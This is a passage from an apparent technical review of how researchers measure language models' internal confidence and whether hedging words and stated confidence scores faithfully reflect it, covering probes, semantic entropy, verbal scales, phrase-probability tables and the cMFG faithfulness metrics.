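Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe how to train a probe. The researcher runs the model on many questions and records the activations at one layer, either at the last token of the question or at the last token of the answer. Each example gets a label, such as "correct" or "wrong". A simple classifier then learns a weight for each activation:

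p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are the learned weights and offset. For a new question, the probe needs only one run of the model. Sampling costs five to ten times as much as a single answer.

A probe's training labels determine what it estimates. A probe trained on correct and wrong answers learns to use whatever in the activations predicts correctness. Kossen and colleagues instead labelled each question by whether ten sampled answers had high or low semantic entropy, which requires no answer key. Their probes transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, but performed worse than measuring semantic entropy directly from samples.

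The main difficulty is getting confidence estimates to stay accurate on kinds of tasks the model wasn't trained to estimate. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on a task of completing passages from stories. Training on all these tasks and on programming raised its AUROC on the story task to 0.853.

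Later results suggest that probes transfer best between similar tasks. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using activations recorded before the model had written anything. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, these probes predicted correctness on several other sets of knowledge questions better than the model's stated confidence did. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) found that a pattern learned from science questions also worked on similar exam subjects but failed on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

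A probe may also detect how hard a question looks instead of how strongly the model favours an answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested for this on 444 programming tasks. Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. The probe reached 0.881 after the researchers removed the linear effect of length from the activations, so it was detecting more than length. Other features of difficulty could still explain part of the result. Even a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information when it writes. Researchers test for that by altering the activations.

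Comparison with a simple baseline also matters for confidence estimates based on sampling. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) used semantic entropy to find a small model's mistakes. Semantic entropy worked well on school mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.871. It also scored well on artificial arithmetic problems, but a rule based on the number of digits and operations did just as well without running a model. Token probability did worse than chance on the arithmetic problems.

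### What outsiders can measure

Probes require activations, so only the developer can use them on a closed model. Outsiders can use option probabilities, token probabilities and P(True) only if the system provides token probabilities, which many deployed systems do not. An outsider could approximate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly and counting how often the model answers "true", though this gives a coarser score.

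Agreement and the simplest version of semantic entropy need only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues used this version of semantic entropy to check 150 claims in GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, at a time when OpenAI did not release the model's token probabilities. A program split each biography into claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the program calculated the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This extends the method to long texts but needs many extra runs of the model.

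Sampling a model repeatedly can cost more than it saves. Pishehvar and colleagues wanted to send a question to a large model only when a small model's samples disagreed. With ten samples per question and 10% of questions sent on, this saves money only if an answer from the large model costs more than 11 times as much as one from the small model.

### How far the methods disagree

Phillips and colleagues tested four open models on trivia questions and compared semantic entropy with probes trained on correctness. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the two scores, where 1 means both put the questions in the same order.

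| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.34 |

Semantic entropy performed better for two of the models, the probe performed better for Qwen, and the two methods tied for Gemma. Even for Gemma, they ranked the questions quite differently. Among the Qwen answers with zero entropy, the probe often gave the wrong ones a higher risk score. Combining the two scores usually improved error detection. These were small models giving short answers, so the size of the disagreement may differ in the largest models.

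Xia and colleagues compared ten methods on 11 models, excluding methods that rely on repeated samples, and none was best on every measure. P(True) had a higher AUROC than the probability of the whole answer on a set of science questions (0.73 against 0.68), but a lower one on PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame (0.80 against 0.84).

They also tested whether each score changed when a new sample gave an answer with a different meaning. The score from a question-only probe did not change, because the probe's input did not include the answer.

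### What this means for faithfulness

The methods disagree partly because of noise and partly because they measure different things. Token probability measures how likely the model is to produce one exact wording. Agreement measures how often the model repeats an answer, P(True) measures the model's assessment of an answer it is given, and a correctness probe estimates the chance that an answer is right. Any estimate of internal confidence therefore depends on the method, and so does any finding that a model's wording is unfaithful to its internal confidence.

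Suppose that all ten samples agree, that P(True) is 0.6, and that the reply says "probably", which readers take to mean about 0.75. The wording understates the model's confidence by 0.25 if confidence is measured by agreement, but overstates it by 0.15 if it is measured by P(True). Semantic entropy would not give a gap, because it is measured in nats (zero in this case) and not as a percentage. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues tested only whether stated confidence rises as semantic entropy falls.

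Probes trained on correctness suit error detection, but agreement and semantic entropy are better for testing faithfulness because they measure how consistent the model's answers are when it is asked the same question repeatedly. A high AUROC does not settle which to use, because it rewards low scores for wrong answers. When a model strongly favours a false answer, a good estimate of its internal confidence should be high, yet a correctness probe learns to score that answer low. If the model states the answer firmly, the probe's low score may indicate an error without showing that the wording is unfaithful.

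Some findings depend less on the method used to estimate confidence. For example, a model may use equally firm wording for answers it repeats every time and answers it gives in only three samples out of ten. If P(True) also differs widely between these answers, the wording fails to follow internal confidence on either measure. A gap of 0.1 or 0.2 under a single method is much weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe their own scores as proxies rather than the model's true uncertainty, and they recommend repeating such comparisons with other estimates.

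## Measuring the confidence that a text expresses

Researchers need a number for the confidence that a model's wording expresses before they can compare it with the model's internal confidence or with the facts. A reply that includes "80%" already contains one, although the number depends on how the researcher asked for it. If the reply says "probably", the researcher has to decide what probability the word stands for.

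### Asking for a number

Researchers can ask a model for its answer and its confidence together. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a common prompt that requests a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. Researchers can also ask for the confidence in a second prompt. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes a set-up in which the model finishes its answer before it is asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, so the request cannot affect the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses a separate request for each of the four options in a multiple-choice question, which also gives confidence scores for options the model would not have chosen.

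Kim and Kang also gave five small open models answers to rate. When the answer was a model's own, the model's stated confidence changed by at most 0.022. But the models gave almost the same confidence to correct answers as to plausible wrong ones taken from another model. Stated confidence can therefore be stable and still contain little information about which answer is right.

Small wording changes seem to matter less. *Look It Up* (2025) compares two phrasings of the confidence request on 100 questions and reports that the scores from the two phrasings correlate at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. However, a correlation would not show whether one phrasing raised every score by the same amount. Xia and colleagues tried seven versions of the request, with different scales and key terms. Stated confidence was less stable across these versions (0.913 on their stability score) than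 when they reworded the question prompt (0.986).

Larger changes of format have larger effects. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) asked models for either a probability or one of twelve phrases, to which GPT-4o had assigned numerical meanings beforehand. With phrases instead of probabilities, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.07 on science questions and from 0.52 to 0.22 on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Asking for several candidate answers, each with a probability, can also reduce calibration error, according to earlier research cited in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). The paper also cites a case in which this made a small model's calibration worse on olympiad mathematics.

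The format also affects whether stated confidence or token probability appears to perform better. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when calculating its token probability. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, while token probability had 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

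### Round numbers and high numbers

Models use only a small part of a 0–100 confidence scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026; a later version of *Rescaling confidence*, cited above) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those.

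Dai and Wang then changed the scale. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's scores were still multiples of five, compared with 94% on the usual scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's scores fell clearly outside the permitted range. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread the scores out, because the models still favoured values near 100.

Dai and Wang found that a confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked best. They measured "metacognitive efficiency", which compares how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it would be expected to, given the model's accuracy. A value of 1 means that no information is lost. Moving from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale raised efficiency from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with little change in accuracy. These gains are modest, but they are due to the scale alone,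 so part of the error in a stated percentage comes from the way models use numbers.

### Human ratings of phrases

The simplest way to turn a hedge into a number is to ask people how much confidence it expresses and average their ratings. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined ratings from psychology and decision research into a table of 115 English phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. "Almost certain" has a value of 0.92, "very likely" 0.853, "likely" 0.655, "possible" 0.464 and "unlikely" 0.198. They score an answer with several phrases by averaging the values, so one containing "very likely" and "possible" gets about 0.66.

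Such tables can also be used to choose a hedge that fits a model's internal confidence, as *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does with averages for 35 expressions.

The average probability that people assign to a word can hide disagreement among them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes human surveys in which some people took "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, so the average of about 37% matches neither group.

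### A phrase as a distribution

One person may use "likely" for a range of probabilities, and different people may understand it differently, so Wang and colleagues represent each such phrase by a distribution over probabilities. They fitted a beta distribution to survey data on how radiologists interpret the phrases in their reports.

They then extended ECE to these distributions. In ordinary ECE, each prediction falls into one bin. In their version, it is divided among the bins in proportion to the phrase's distribution. The accuracy in bin m becomes

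acc<sub>m</sub> = Σ<sub>n</sub> w<sub>nm</sub> y<sub>n</sub> / Σ<sub>n</sub> w<sub>nm</sub>

where w<sub>nm</sub> is the share of prediction n's distribution that lies in bin m, and y<sub>n</sub> is 1 if the condition was present and 0 if not. The rest of the calculation is as before. For example, "maybe" could have the distribution Beta(2, 2), a symmetrical hump centred on 0.5. With five equal bins, a report of "maybe pneumonia" counts as 0.10 of a case in the lowest bin, 0.25 in the next, 0.30 in the middle one, and then 0.25 and 0.10.

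The new ECE is not comparable with the old one. Suppose a radiologist writes "maybe" in every report and half of the patients have the condition. If "maybe" means exactly 0.5, ECE is 0. With the distribution and many narrow bins, ECE is about 0.19, because overestimates of the risk by readers who take "maybe" as 70% no longer cancel out underestimates by readers who take it as 30%.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to 2,662 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital, checking each against a CT report for the same patient, which they treated as correct. Radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used "likely". They were also underconfident about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about infection, so a phrase could be well calibrated for one condition and not for another. The language model that extracted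 the findings from the reports made some mistakes, especially with the CT reports, and these add error to the results.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fits a distribution to the confidence scores that readers give a whole statement instead of a single phrase, because hedges interact with each other and with their context. The distribution's average gives the perceived confidence, and its spread shows how much readers disagree. But language models supply the scores in place of human readers, so the method measures disagreement among people only if the models disagree in the same way.

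### Scoring decisiveness with a second model

No list covers every way of expressing doubt, so many researchers have a second model, called a judge, score the text. Yona and colleagues' decisiveness score works this way. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues ask a judge to rate how assertive a statement is from 0.0 to 1.0. Their prompt includes examples of how to rank hedges. One example ranks "likely" above "probable", although people rated "probable" slightly higher in Duan and colleagues' table (0.682 against 0.655).

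Assertiveness also differs from the probability a sentence expresses. "It is very unlikely that the treatment works" is quite assertive, although it gives the treatment a low chance of working. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests its judge against human ratings of assertiveness for long texts and a survey of probability phrases for short ones.

Measures of expressed confidence differ in how they score refusals. Liu and colleagues assign a decisiveness of 1.0 to a reply that avoids the question, while Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, told their human raters to score such replies 0. More refusals could therefore raise or lower the average score, depending on the convention.

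Tao, Yeh and colleagues also tested how closely judges' ratings match people's. They had four models write uncertain answers to factual questions, and paid people to rate the confidence of 10,000 of these answers from 0 to 100. With the decisiveness prompt of Yona and colleagues, GPT-5's ratings had a mean squared error of 278 against the average human ratings, or a typical error of about 17 points. A simpler prompt reduced the typical error to about 14 points, and a small model trained on human ratings had a typical error of about 7.

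Even these figures may overstate agreement with individual readers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for each confidence level, which left about a quarter of the original 50,000. This removed careless answers but probably also some genuine disagreement. The small model had a further advantage because its training ratings were filtered the same way. About 60% of the test sentences expressed moderate confidence, so the results are less informative about very confident or very doubtful ones.

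Petridis and colleagues tested how models interpret phrases without surrounding text. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven phrases, ten times per phrase. The average values were in the same order as in human studies and mostly close to the human values, but somewhat higher overall. "Possible" differed most, at about 51 for models and 37 for people. Petridis and colleagues also had models turn a number into a phrase and the phrase back into a number. Most models recovered something close to the original number, but a few did no better than chance.

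Petridis and colleagues cite research by Belém and colleagues in which models gave the same uncertainty phrase a higher number when they judged the accompanying statement true. People showed this bias too, but much less strongly. A judge with this bias would score "it is likely that" higher before a well-known fact than before a falsehood, which would make the wording look better calibrated than it is. Judges can probably distinguish a plain assertion from "I'm really not sure", but with errors of this size they cannot reliably distinguish an expressed confidence of 0.70 from one of 0.85.

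### The accuracy of answers with a given hedge

Another approach scores a hedge by how often the answers containing it are correct, rather than by readers' judgments. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, give an example from GPT-4o's answers to yes-or-no questions. The phrase "fairly certain" accompanied 31 answers, and 20 were correct, so its score is 64.5%. Because there were so few answers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 47% to 79%.

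This score measures how accurate the answers containing a phrase are, rather than how much confidence the phrase conveys. By definition, each hedge is perfectly calibrated on the answers used to calculate its score, so the score needs to be tested on other questions. Liu, Zong and colleagues did this with seven models and seven sets of questions. The average ECE was 8.2% on new questions from the same set but 17.7% on questions from a different set. The ranking of hedges by score also changed, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21 between sets. The scores tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy, as one would expect if the model used the same phrases on easy and hard questions. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) adapts the method to faithful calibration by averaging the model's internal confidence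 over the sentences that contain a hedge.

Duan and colleagues used a related method to compare models with people. They gave models a list of uncertainty phrases to include in their answers, then assigned each phrase a number and adjusted the numbers until they best predicted which answers were correct. They used 300 training questions from each set and made phrases with similar spelling take similar values. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions:

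| Phrase | Human ratings | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and people attach different meanings to these phrases. But the fitted numbers depend on whether answers were correct, not on any definition of "very likely" given by GPT-4o. Some of the numbers are also implausible. "Likely" has a value of 0.000, which implies that an answer hedged only with that word is always wrong, and "because" has the same value as "very likely". For GPT-3.5 Turbo, "not completely confident" has a value of 0.760 on science questions and 0.003 on medical ones. Many of these values probably rest on very few answers.

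The evidence better supports a more limited conclusion, that the human meaning of a phrase can be a poor guide to whether the model's answer is correct. On school mathematics problems, the human values gave an AUROC of 0.41 for GPT-4o's answers, which is worse than guessing, while the fitted values gave about 0.6.

### Putting given risks into words

A model's choice of words is easier to test when the researcher supplies the probability, because the model's own knowledge no longer matters. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models this way in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They created 100 distributions, with the most likely risk ranging from 5% to 95% and with varying spread, and showed the models 100 values from each. The models had to describe the risk with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and the uncertainty of the prediction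 with one of seven others. The supposed predictions concerned floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and hikes to see the aurora.

GPT-5.4 chose the same phrases every time it saw the same prompt. It also scored 0.96 out of 1, while the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. The score mainly measures whether higher risks receive stronger phrases, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused, so a model that consistently exaggerates could still score well. To check for this, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the models' choices with probability ranges set by experts. GPT-5.4 differed from the middle of the expert range by an average of 0.08, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for the other models they report, which tended to overstate the risk. Stating the most likely risk in the prompt did not improve the scores, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words rather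 than reading the data.

All the models did much worse at describing the uncertainty of the prediction. None scored above 0.40. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, but its score rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by variance. Models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". The study's design may explain part of this result, because even the widest distributions had a standard deviation of only about 0.07, and "completely uncertain" is a poor description of a prediction of 55%, give or take 7 points.

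## How closely models' words follow their internal confidence

Researchers can test faithful calibration by measuring the confidence a claim's wording expresses and the model's internal confidence in the claim, then subtracting one from the other. Yona and colleagues built a score on this difference in 2024, and most later studies use it or a variant. A good score can be misleading, because some ways of wording answers score well even though they ignore internal confidence completely.

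### The faithfulness score

For a response with N claims, the score is

F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ<sub>n</sub> |dec<sub>n</sub> − conf<sub>n</sub>|

where dec<sub>n</sub> is the decisiveness of claim n and conf<sub>n</sub> is the model's internal confidence in it, usually measured by the agreement of repeated samples. F is 1 when the two match on every claim. Suppose a reply calls Obama a politician with a decisiveness of 1.0 and gives his birth year with a decisiveness of 0.5. If all the samples support the profession and 80% support the year, the gaps are 0 and 0.3, and F is 0.85. It would also be 0.85 if only 20% of the samples supported the year, so a needless hedge costs as much as a missing one.

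Averaging F over all the answers would favour models that are usually confident. A model that states everything firmly has a decisiveness of 1 on every answer, so its F equals its internal confidence, and if that averages 0.9, the model would score 0.9. Yona and colleagues therefore leave out refusals, sort the remaining answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average F within each bin, and then average the ten results. They call this score cMFG, for conditional mean faithful generation. A bin with five answers counts as much as a bin with 500, so a few low-confidence answers can have a large effect on the score.

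### What uninformative wording scores

Consider a model that always sounds certain. At internal confidence c its faithfulness is c, and the average of c over all levels from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so its cMFG is 0.5. Now consider a model that always sounds half-certain. Its gap is |0.5 − c|, which runs from 0 to 0.5 and averages 0.25, so its cMFG is 0.75. In general, a constant decisiveness d scores

1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

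which is highest at d = 0.5.

Yona and colleagues treat a cMFG of 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores internal confidence, such as always answering decisively or answering at a random level of decisiveness. Random levels score 0.5 only if each answer sounds either completely certain or completely doubtful. Levels drawn evenly from 0 to 1 would score 0.67. A cMFG of 0.6 or 0.7 therefore doesn't prove that a model hedges more when it is less confident, since the model could get that score by hedging every answer moderately.

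cMFG has another weakness when a model's internal confidence covers only part of the scale, because some bins are then empty. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, give the example of a perfectly faithful model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1. If each empty bin counts as 0.5, the model scores only 0.70. Their revised metric, cMFG*, sorts the answers by internal confidence, divides them into groups of equal size, and weights each group by the width of the confidence interval it covers:

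cMFG* = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub> f<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>

where f<sub>j</sub> is the average faithfulness in group j and w<sub>j</sub> is the width of its interval. The result approximates an even average over the range of confidence that the model actually shows.

This changes the baselines unless a model's confidence is spread over the whole scale. The table assumes that confidence is spread evenly over the range in each column heading.

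| Wording | cMFG and cMFG*, range 0 to 1 | cMFG, range 0.6 to 1 | cMFG*, range 0.6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain (1.0) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Always half-certain (0.5) | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Always fairly certain (0.8) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Matches internal confidence | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Under cMFG*, a model that always expresses certainty scores the midpoint of its confidence range, so the same score can be good for one model and poor for another.

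A few doubtful answers can also distort cMFG*. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers have an internal confidence of 1.0 and the other 100 are scattered between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.7. If the answers are split by confidence into ten groups of 100, the lowest group covers almost the whole scale and determines almost the whole score. A model that always expresses certainty would then score about 0.7, even though its internal confidence goes as low as 0.

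### Models with and without a request to hedge

Yona and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, on PopQA and on real search queries. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, although even the most confident averaged only about 0.8 in internal confidence on PopQA. They scored between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the always-certain baseline.

Asking the models to hedge when unsure helped in some cases. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, but fell back to 0.53 when the prompt also contained worked examples. GPT-4 did best with the examples, at 0.63. Even in two of the best-scoring cases, decisiveness and internal confidence were only weakly correlated. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and firmly stated others they gave inconsistently.

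In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and 1,000 questions from each of ten sets. The questions covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and reading, and some had no answer. When not asked to hedge, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Liu and colleagues then tried four prompts that asked for uncertainty in different ways. With the best prompt for each model and question set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. Although choosing the best prompt afterwards favours the models, the highest score for any model on any set was 0.72. A model that always expressed half-certainty would score 0.75 over the full range of confidence.

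The wording of the request made little difference. Liu and colleagues also tested five models with 12 more elaborate strategies, such as step-by-step instructions, assigned personalities and promised rewards. The best raised a model's average by up to about 0.08, but none worked across all models and question sets.

Some of the low scores probably have a technical cause. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on HaluEval, where the task is to judge whether a given response contains false information, and no prompt raised the score. A model that always expresses certainty could score zero only if its internal confidence were zero on every answer, so the score may come from how the method handled these answers or the empty bins. Without HaluEval, the model's average with the best prompts would be 0.67 instead of 0.61.

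Liu and colleagues ran a check that does not depend on these baselines. For each model, they calculated the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average internal confidence across the combinations of prompt and question set. The correlation was not statistically significant in 14 of the 16 models. The exceptions were the base model Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.65, and an early training stage of Tulu 3 8B, at 0.40. On the whole, models did not sound more certain in the settings where their answers were more consistent.

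Faithfulness also did not improve reliably with model size or on easier questions. With the best prompts, Qwen2.5's score rose only from 0.59 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.62 at 72 billion, and Tulu 3's fell from 0.55 at 8 billion to 0.50 at 70 billion. For GPT-4o mini and the three versions of Tulu 3 8B, faithfulness tended to be higher where internal confidence was less well calibrated to the facts, as measured by a higher ECE, with rank correlations from 0.43 to 0.58.

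### GPT-5 and Gemini 3

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues tested three more recent models on the same ten sets to compare with their own training method. In a system prompt, they told each model that it had excellent awareness of its own uncertainty and asked it to hedge precisely when unsure. The last two columns give cMFG* on the obscure facts of PopQA and on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

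| Model | Accuracy | cMFG | cMFG* | PopQA | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The models' ranking depends on the metric, with Gemini 3 Flash ahead under cMFG and Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead under cMFG*. More capable models do not necessarily score higher. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller and older model, reached a cMFG* of 0.67 with a prompt from *MetaFaith*.

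How good these scores are depends on how internal confidence was distributed. If it were spread evenly over the scale, an always-certain model would score 0.5 and a half-certain model 0.75, and all three models would fall between them. But the two metrics would then nearly agree, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro they differ by 0.16. Empty bins counted as 0.5 could explain the whole difference only if about four bins in five were empty. More likely, most answers had high internal confidence and only a few were doubtful. An always-certain model could then score well above 0.5 on cMFG*, which would make a score of 0.70 much less impressive.

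There is also doubt about the decisiveness scores, which come from a small judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this judge on short hedged answers, using a similar prompt. When the judge rated one answer at a time, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.44 with human ratings of the hedges, compared with 0.83 when it rated twenty together. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues found in their own check that the judge agreed with people. Even so, the 0.05 difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash is too small to support a firm ranking.

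The researchers also switched off extended reasoning or set it to the minimum, so answers that follow long reasoning might score differently. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and these scores may not apply to them.

### Whether a model uses each hedge consistently

The tests above score hedges by how people interpret them, but a model might use hedges differently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was about 0.9, it would score as unfaithful on these tests, but a user who knew this pattern could still infer its confidence from the word.

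Liu and Cohan looked for such habits in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. They asked the models to use at most one hedge per sentence, then used a second model to extract the hedges. They averaged the internal confidence behind each hedge that appeared at least ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as another expression.

They then used these averages to predict internal confidence in other sentences with the same hedge. Depending on the model, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set and 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different set. For GPT-5 the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so "probably" could reflect a very different internal confidence in an answer about trivia than in one about science.

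Gemini 3.1 Pro appears more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but the average confidence behind its hedges hardly differed. Liu and Cohan measured this spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which was 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, 0.16 for GPT-5 and up to 0.29 for other models. With a mean of 0.8, a value of 0.08 would be a standard deviation of about 0.06. Predictions are easy when every hedge accompanies roughly the same internal confidence, but the user then learns little from the choice of hedge. Liu and Cohan note that internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within a task, so the models had differences to express.

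The order of the expressions seemed more stable. When Liu and Cohan ranked them by average internal confidence, the rankings from different question sets had a correlation of at least 0.68 for most models. Much of this correlation came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. The presence of a hedge therefore seems to indicate internal confidence more reliably than the choice between "likely" and "possibly".

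The same hedge also tended to accompany higher internal confidence on easier question sets. For GPT-5, the correlation between a hedge's average internal confidence on a question set and the model's accuracy on that set was 0.63.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer. A trace often contains phrases such as "wait" or "I'm not sure", and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* tests whether these follow internal confidence. The study covers seven models and five sets of hard problems in mathematics, science, law and multi-step reasoning. It compares the decisiveness of each step with three estimates of internal confidence:

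- A sampling estimate gives the model the trace up to a certain step, draws ten continuations, and counts the share consistent with the original step. This is costly, so the researchers check at most 20 steps per trace.
- A token-based estimate, DeepConf, takes the five most probable tokens at each position and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities. The average is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other four then have very small probabilities.
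- A recurrent estimate, RCC, uses the model's activations to link each step to the one before it, and mixes the probabilities of the current tokens with the confidence carried over from earlier steps.

The confidence estimates gave different results for the same traces. Of the two models with the fullest results, QwQ-32B had an average cMFG* of 0.76 with DeepConf, 0.73 with RCC and 0.67 with sampling. The other, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.78 with DeepConf, 0.77 with RCC and 0.66 with sampling. Across individual steps, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.45 with DeepConf, 0.21 with RCC and 0.16 with sampling.

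The high scores for DeepConf should be treated with caution because its scale is partly arbitrary. The researchers divide the average by 8, a number they chose from the values in early runs, and cap the result at 1. If the top token has a probability of 0.96 and the next four have 0.01 each, the confidence is only 0.46. Any gap between confidence and decisiveness therefore depends partly on the choice of 8. The correlation is more informative because it does not require the two scales to match.

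How faithful a model's wording appears can depend heavily on how its internal confidence is estimated. In one trace, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence from a court opinion overruled an earlier decision, and correctly answered no. Its reasoning was tentative, with an average decisiveness of 0.57. Average internal confidence was 0.68 by DeepConf, 0.73 by RCC and 0.88 by sampling, with faithfulness scores of 0.87, 0.75 and 0.62 respectively. The wording was therefore nearly faithful according to DeepConf but much too cautious according to sampling.

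The models' wording understated their internal confidence in 65% of cases when confidence was measured with RCC and in 54% with DeepConf. With the sampling estimate, understatement and overstatement were almost equally common. The wording could still be far firmer than a model's accuracy justified. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the 8-billion-parameter model got 6% right with an average decisiveness of 0.68.

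To isolate the effect of training a model to reason, the researchers compared two instruction-tuned models with versions that another team had trained further on long traces in mathematics and science. These are the results on graduate-level questions, with internal confidence estimated by RCC:

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.821 |
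| The same, trained to reason | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.884 |
| The same, trained to reason | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.642 |

After this training the models sounded much more hesitant, but their internal confidence rose slightly. The researchers conclude that the training made the wording more cautious but not more faithful. Before training, Qwen scored 0.884 because it sounded certain nearly all the time, with a decisiveness of 0.959, and its internal confidence was also high nearly all the time. The drop in score after training is strong evidence that the hesitant phrases do not reflect internal confidence, but it does little to show that the original model had adjusted its wording to each step.

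Prompts asking for faithful hedging had almost no effect on the average cMFG* of reasoning models, although they sometimes improved accuracy. With one such prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 63% to 77%, while its cMFG* changed by 0.01 or less under all three estimates.

### Stated scores and single answers

Zhang and colleagues tested numerical confidence instead of wording, so they did not need a judge. They asked 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, they compared this rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. On two tasks with free-text answers, they compared it with semantic entropy.

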